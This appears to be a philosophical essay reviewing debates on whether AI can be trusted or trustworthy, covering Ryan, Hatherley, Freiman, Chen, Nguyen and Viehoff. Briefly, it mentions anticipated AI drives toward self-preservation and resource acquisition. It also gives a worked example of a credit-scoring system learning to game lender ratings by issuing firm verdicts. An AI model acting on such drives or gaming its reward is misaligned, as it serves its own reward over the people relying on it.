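Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (2025), argued that trustworthiness never belongs to the artifact alone, but to a network in which people still play a fundamental role. In their view, trust in the strict sense holds between human beings and extends to machines by analogy. Someone who trusts an AI system's output trusts the process behind it and the designers who organised that process, and those designers belong to a network that includes developers, producers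 and regulators. Even calling a model reliable is a kind of shorthand, because its reliability depends on how people built it, who is using it and for what.

The hospital score supports this view, because the same software may work on one ward and fail on another where the patients are older. Its reliability therefore depends partly on whoever decided to use it there. But it is hard to complain to a network, and Caltagirone and colleagues acknowledge that their perspective does not automatically settle who is responsible for what an AI system produces. A clinician with 30 readmitted patients needs to know whether the developer, the hospital or the regulator should have noticed the difference in age. On Nickel's account, she can at least turn to the people who invited her trust.

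McIntyre, Conover and Russo (2025), in *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI*, widened the network further to include politicians, media organisations, universities and government bodies, which may have no part in developing AI but influence whether the public trusts it. They concluded that policymakers who want trustworthy AI must first restore public trust in democratic institutions. This is more plausible for trust than for trustworthiness, because a newspaper campaign could double or halve the number of patients who trust the hospital's risk score without changing the score's accuracy.

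## How writers on AI have used and opposed the argument

In 2019 a group of 52 experts advising the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group called for trustworthiness in the organisations that build and use AI, in the socio-technical systems around it and in the technology itself. Philosophers soon objected to the guidelines. Few of them worked from the 2010 paper by Nickel, Franssen and Kroes, but their arguments rely on the same premises.

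### AI as something people only rely on

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, cites the 2010 paper for the idea that trust is simply prediction on a rational-choice account. He rejects that account because he thinks prediction alone isn't trust, even between people.

On Ryan's analysis, a person who trusts has confidence in the other party, believes it competent and is vulnerable to what it does. On the accounts of trust he accepts as genuine, she must also be open to betrayal and ascribe a suitable motive to the other party. A passenger in a self-driving car can meet the first three conditions, but the car cannot betray her and has no suitable motive. To show why motive matters, Ryan borrows an example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The staff can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but it would be odd to say they trust him.

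Ryan also uses the philosopher Onora O'Neill's observation that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but need not agree about whether to trust that person. This is weaker support than it seems, because a rational-choice account of trust also allows such disagreement. Suppose two patients both think a diagnostic program is right 90% of the time, but a mistake would harm one of them much more than the other. That patient might rely on the program only if it were right at least 95% of the time, while the other might accept 80%. On a rational-choice account, only the second patient trusts the program, although both agree about its reliability.

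Ryan argues that AI does not satisfy accounts of trust that require goodwill, because nothing matters to it. Programmers can give a system goals and make it imitate emotion, but in Ryan's view it feels nothing when someone depends on it. Nickel, Franssen and Kroes made a weaker claim in 2010, that motives such as goodwill do not straightforwardly apply to technology.

Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, makes a similar argument without drawing on the 2010 paper. In his example, a burglar relies on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday, as she has for a month, and a patient relies on the doctor who has treated his chronic illness for 15 years. Only the patient trusts the person he relies on, and Hatherley attributes this difference to the doctor's motives and obligations. An AI system has no motives and cannot bear obligations.

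As long as AI is a tool like a stethoscope, Brendan can still trust the doctor who interprets its results. But if a system becomes more accurate than doctors at diagnosis, doctors will be obliged to defer to it, and Brendan's care will then depend on a system he can rely on but not trust.

Hatherley goes too far in comparing trust in an AI system to trust in the sun to rise. A diagnostic program has a function, so a missed tumour can be a malfunction, and Nickel based his account of entitlement on such facts. But the worry about patients doesn't depend on the comparison, because Brendan may lose a valuable relationship if a more accurate program replaces much of what Dr Smith did, whether or not his attitude to the program counts as trust.

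### Who answers when a system fails

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the Commission's expert group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also called it a marketing narrative invented by industry. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, separates these two charges. Whether companies promoted the concept does not determine whether it makes sense.

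Freiman concentrates on the concept and warns that it can lead people to misplace responsibility. People who regard a system as trustworthy may start to treat it as a moral agent. When it fails, they may then blame the system, which cannot be held responsible, and look less closely at those who designed, deployed or audited it. Ryan imagines a carmaker that responds to a crash by saying that the car made its own decision. Some philosophers argue that nobody controls a learning system well enough to be responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that companies already have to answer for the safety of their products, and that a product's autonomy doesn't change this.

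It is unclear whether calling a system trustworthy leads people to blame it. Nickel replies that a clinician can trust an application while the people who supplied it bear the obligations. Viehoff cites research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman in which people who thought AI could be judged trustworthy were no more likely to hold it fully morally responsible. This finding counts against the simplest version of the worry, although people might assign blame differently after a real accident.

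Even if the danger is real, the concept may still apply, because a word can be accurate and still mislead people. Ryan and Hatherley both propose "reliable AI" as a replacement. The case for it therefore combines a claim about what machines lack with a prediction about how people will behave.

### Intentionality borrowed from designers

Chen discusses the 2010 paper but argues that AI has some of what a motivation-attributing account requires. The argument rests on intentionality, which in philosophy means being about something or directed at it. A person's belief that it is raining has original intentionality, because it is about the rain without anyone having assigned it that meaning. The word "milk" on a shopping list has derived intentionality, because it means milk only through the people who write and read it. Chen holds that AI systems have at least derived intentionality, since people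 design and use them for purposes, and that this helps justify normative expectations of them.

Derived intentionality is not a motive. A shopping list can be about milk without having any desire for it. Suppose a nurse who worries about her patients designs a program that reminds them to take their pills. The program's messages get their purpose from her, but the concern is hers alone. A patient who trusts the program because of that concern is trusting the nurse, which is the answer Pitt and Origgi gave.

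Chen also makes a stronger claim, that a system with sensors and a suitable history can have simple intentional states of its own. For example, when a credit-scoring system asks a borrower for a bank statement, the request is about the statement and is satisfied only if the borrower sends it. This may show that the system represents the world, but a system can represent someone's situation without having any goodwill towards them, just as Hatherley's burglar has a very accurate picture of Jane's movements but no goodwill towards her.

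Chen sees something more like a will in the drives that some researchers expect many AI systems to develop, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. These drives would be motives of a sort, but not ones that give users a reason to trust the systems.

The desire for esteem is more promising. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that people who want others to think well of them have a reason to live up to trust. Chen proposes giving AI systems a counterpart to this desire through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward. Lenders and independent parties would rate the credit-scoring system's decisions, and the ratings would form part of its reward.

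Suppose lenders give five stars to a firm verdict that proves right, one star to one that proves wrong, and two stars to a request for more documents. If the system's verdicts are right 60% of the time, they earn an average of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 stars, so the system will learn to give firm verdicts even when a lender would be better off waiting. Chen acknowledges that systems can exploit badly specified rewards, but regards this as a general problem for AI research. The problem matters here because a system can earn esteem without deserving trust, and goodwill was supposed to make the difference.

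People who want a good reputation have the same weakness, and Hardin's account of trust as encapsulated interest allows for some of it. But Hardin did not think his account extended to machines. In a passage that Hatherley quotes, he said he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one designed to find out and serve his interests. He wanted the other party to take his interests into account because they were his.

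Language-model agents, which can carry out tasks through their users' accounts, are a harder case than a credit scorer. Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, whereas these agents handle many kinds of task. An agent can state that its user is counting on it to book a train before prices rise, and can prioritise the task for that reason. This behaviour doesn't establish that the agent is moved by the user's dependence if being moved requires feeling something. But the agent may meet Jones's condition if being moved requires only that a representation of the dependence favourably affects what it does. The 2010 argument did not depend on which reading is right, because a simple program that adjusts its messages by rule fails on both.

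Chen's more cautious fallback is to speak of trustworthy AI "ecosystems" made up of companies, researchers and users. This avoids the difficulties about machine motives, but it does so by looking for trustworthiness in people and organisations.

### Trust as an end to checking

Another way to resist the 2010 argument is to deny that an account of trust without reference to motives must reduce to a judgment of reliability. Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò proposed such an account, which they call simple trust. As Viehoff reports it, a person has simple trust in a system if she is willing to rely on it for some goal and plans to do so without gathering more information about whether it can achieve that goal. A clinician who relies on a risk score has simple trust in it only once she stops checking it against every patient's chart.

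Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, applies a similar idea to a climbing rope. A novice may know that modern ropes don't break in ordinary use, and may already be hanging from one, but still be unable to stop worrying. She relies on the rope and judges it reliable, but Nguyen says she does not yet fully trust it. In one training method, she climbs a little above her last anchor point and jumps off, repeatedly, until falling bores her. She trusts the rope once she stops thinking about it and can concentrate on the climb.

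For Nguyen, to trust something to perform is to have "an attitude of not questioning" that it will. Someone who trusts a rope, for example, is disposed to accept immediately that it will hold and to deflect questions about that acceptance. Nguyen models this attitude on Holton's account of resolutions, in which a person intends to do something and also intends not to let that intention be deflected. The person may still reconsider after finding a cut in the rope, but not because of minor doubts. People need this attitude because their attention is limited, and they could do very little if they had to keep checking everything they depend on.

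The best evidence that the attitude is distinct comes from a car accident in which another driver swerved across a country road and hit Nguyen head-on. Afterwards, Nguyen would have given the same estimate of other drivers' goodwill as before and relied on them just as much, but could no longer do so without suspicion. Nguyen's judgment of their reliability does not seem to have changed either, since one collision is little evidence about the average driver. It is therefore at least plausible that the accident took away Nguyen's trust.

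Nguyen accepts that trust must be open to betrayal and argues that trust in objects can be. People speak of being betrayed by a failing memory or shaky hands, though these have made no commitments to anyone. Nguyen attributes this to memory and hands being parts of how a person functions, and argues that external things can become parts in a similar way. A driver reacts sharply when the steering fails because she had come to use the car almost as an extension of herself, whereas a collapsing bookshelf merely annoys its owner. Nguyen doesn't claim that steering deserves moral criticism, and presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside trust in agents.

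Nguyen's account gives up some distinctions that other accounts draw. After a year of Mondays, the burglar might stop wondering whether Jane will leave the house, and by Nguyen's definition he would then trust her. Viehoff makes the same point about Kant's neighbours. Nguyen can reply that they trust in one sense of the word and not in the other, but then the unquestioning attitude can't distinguish trust from reliance in the way Baier wanted. Nguyen's account also gives the climber no grounds for complaint against anybody if her rope breaks.

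A further difficulty is that Nickel, Franssen and Kroes asked in 2010 what it is for technology to *deserve* trust. Presumably a thing deserves unquestioning trust if people can safely stop checking it, which depends mostly, but perhaps not entirely, on reliability. Suppose two search tools each give one wrong answer in a hundred. One marks the answers that are more likely to be wrong, and its makers announce any changes. The other gives no warning, and its makers change it without notice. A user can more safely stop checking the first tool, even though the two are equally reliable.

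Nguyen has a related worry about Google Search, which directs its users' attention and can change without their knowledge. Nguyen regards adopting such technologies too readily as a new kind of gullibility. "Trustworthy" could then mean somewhat more than "accurate", although an engineer could list the extra conditions as further performance requirements.

### Choosing what the word should cover

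Viehoff discusses Nickel's later work, but he asks which concept of trust it would be best to have, rather than whether the existing one applies to machines. Astronomers asked the same kind of question about "planet" in 2006, when they adopted a definition that excluded Pluto. Viehoff uses his four requirements for an account of trust to compare a narrow concept, which covers only agents, with a wide one, which also covers objects.

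| Requirement | Narrow concept | Wide concept |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguish trust from reliance | Trusting people can motivate them to perform | Trusting something means no longer checking it |
| Explain why trust is rational and how it supports cooperation | People respond to others' trust and expectations | People can make plans once they stop monitoring |
| Account for feelings when trust fails | Betrayal | Shock at a sudden reversal |
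| Account for distrust | Not relying on someone to meet a commitment | Questioning or monitoring |

Viehoff finds neither concept of trust clearly better, provided that everyone knows which one they are using. The wide concept's main difficulty is accounting for how people feel when trust fails. He argues that "betrayal" is often too strong a word even between people, since a lecturer whose student misses an online appointment is only slightly annoyed. He suggests that failures of trust all involve surprise at the reversal of a reasonable expectation. But a late frost can surprise a farmer in this way, and Nguyen observes that farmers do not seem to feel betrayed by the weather. The wide concept can account for the feelings only because Viehoff requires surprise rather than betrayal.

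People do not all use one concept consistently. Viehoff borrows the philosopher Sally Haslanger's example of a school where staff would define a parent as a biological parent but in practice use the word for whoever mainly looks after the child. In the same way, people might call an AI system trustworthy in the wide sense and still expect the goodwill that belongs to the narrow one. This is how Viehoff understands Ryan's worry. He points out that people could remove the mismatch either by no longer applying the word to AI or by learning to explain it differently.

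Viehoff's main reason for keeping the wide use is that it allows for distrust. If a machine is not the kind of thing anyone can trust, nobody can distrust it either, and people can only decline to rely on it. Many people have little choice about using systems they don't understand, run by large companies. He thinks being able to regard these systems with suspicion and anger is probably worth the risk that some people will think too well of them. Open distrust might also push designers to do better, much as therapeutic trust is meant to make a teenager more responsible.

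This underestimates the narrow concept, under which people can still distrust companies, as Volkswagen's customers could after the emissions scandal. They can't distrust the system itself, though, and that may matter when they can't tell who is behind it. Viehoff recognises that a purely wide concept also has a drawback. If "I distrust this program" means only "I keep checking it", it no longer implies that anyone ought to have done better, and it puts less pressure on designers. He therefore sees some reason to prefer a moderate account like Nickel's, which keeps the expectation that artifacts ought to perform.

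The choice between the two uses depends partly on how people would reason under each, which Viehoff admits is hard to predict. He cites evidence from 2022 that laypeople seem more willing to trust untrustworthy AI agents than untrustworthy humans, which is a reason for caution about calling AI trustworthy. Freiman doubts that philosophers will have much influence on the term. Authorities in the United States, China and the European Union had already used the phrase "trustworthy AI" in their work on legislation, and he expected it to survive the objections. He advises critics to focus less on correcting the term and more on the institutions behind the technology, including what can be learned from public distrust about who holds power over AI.
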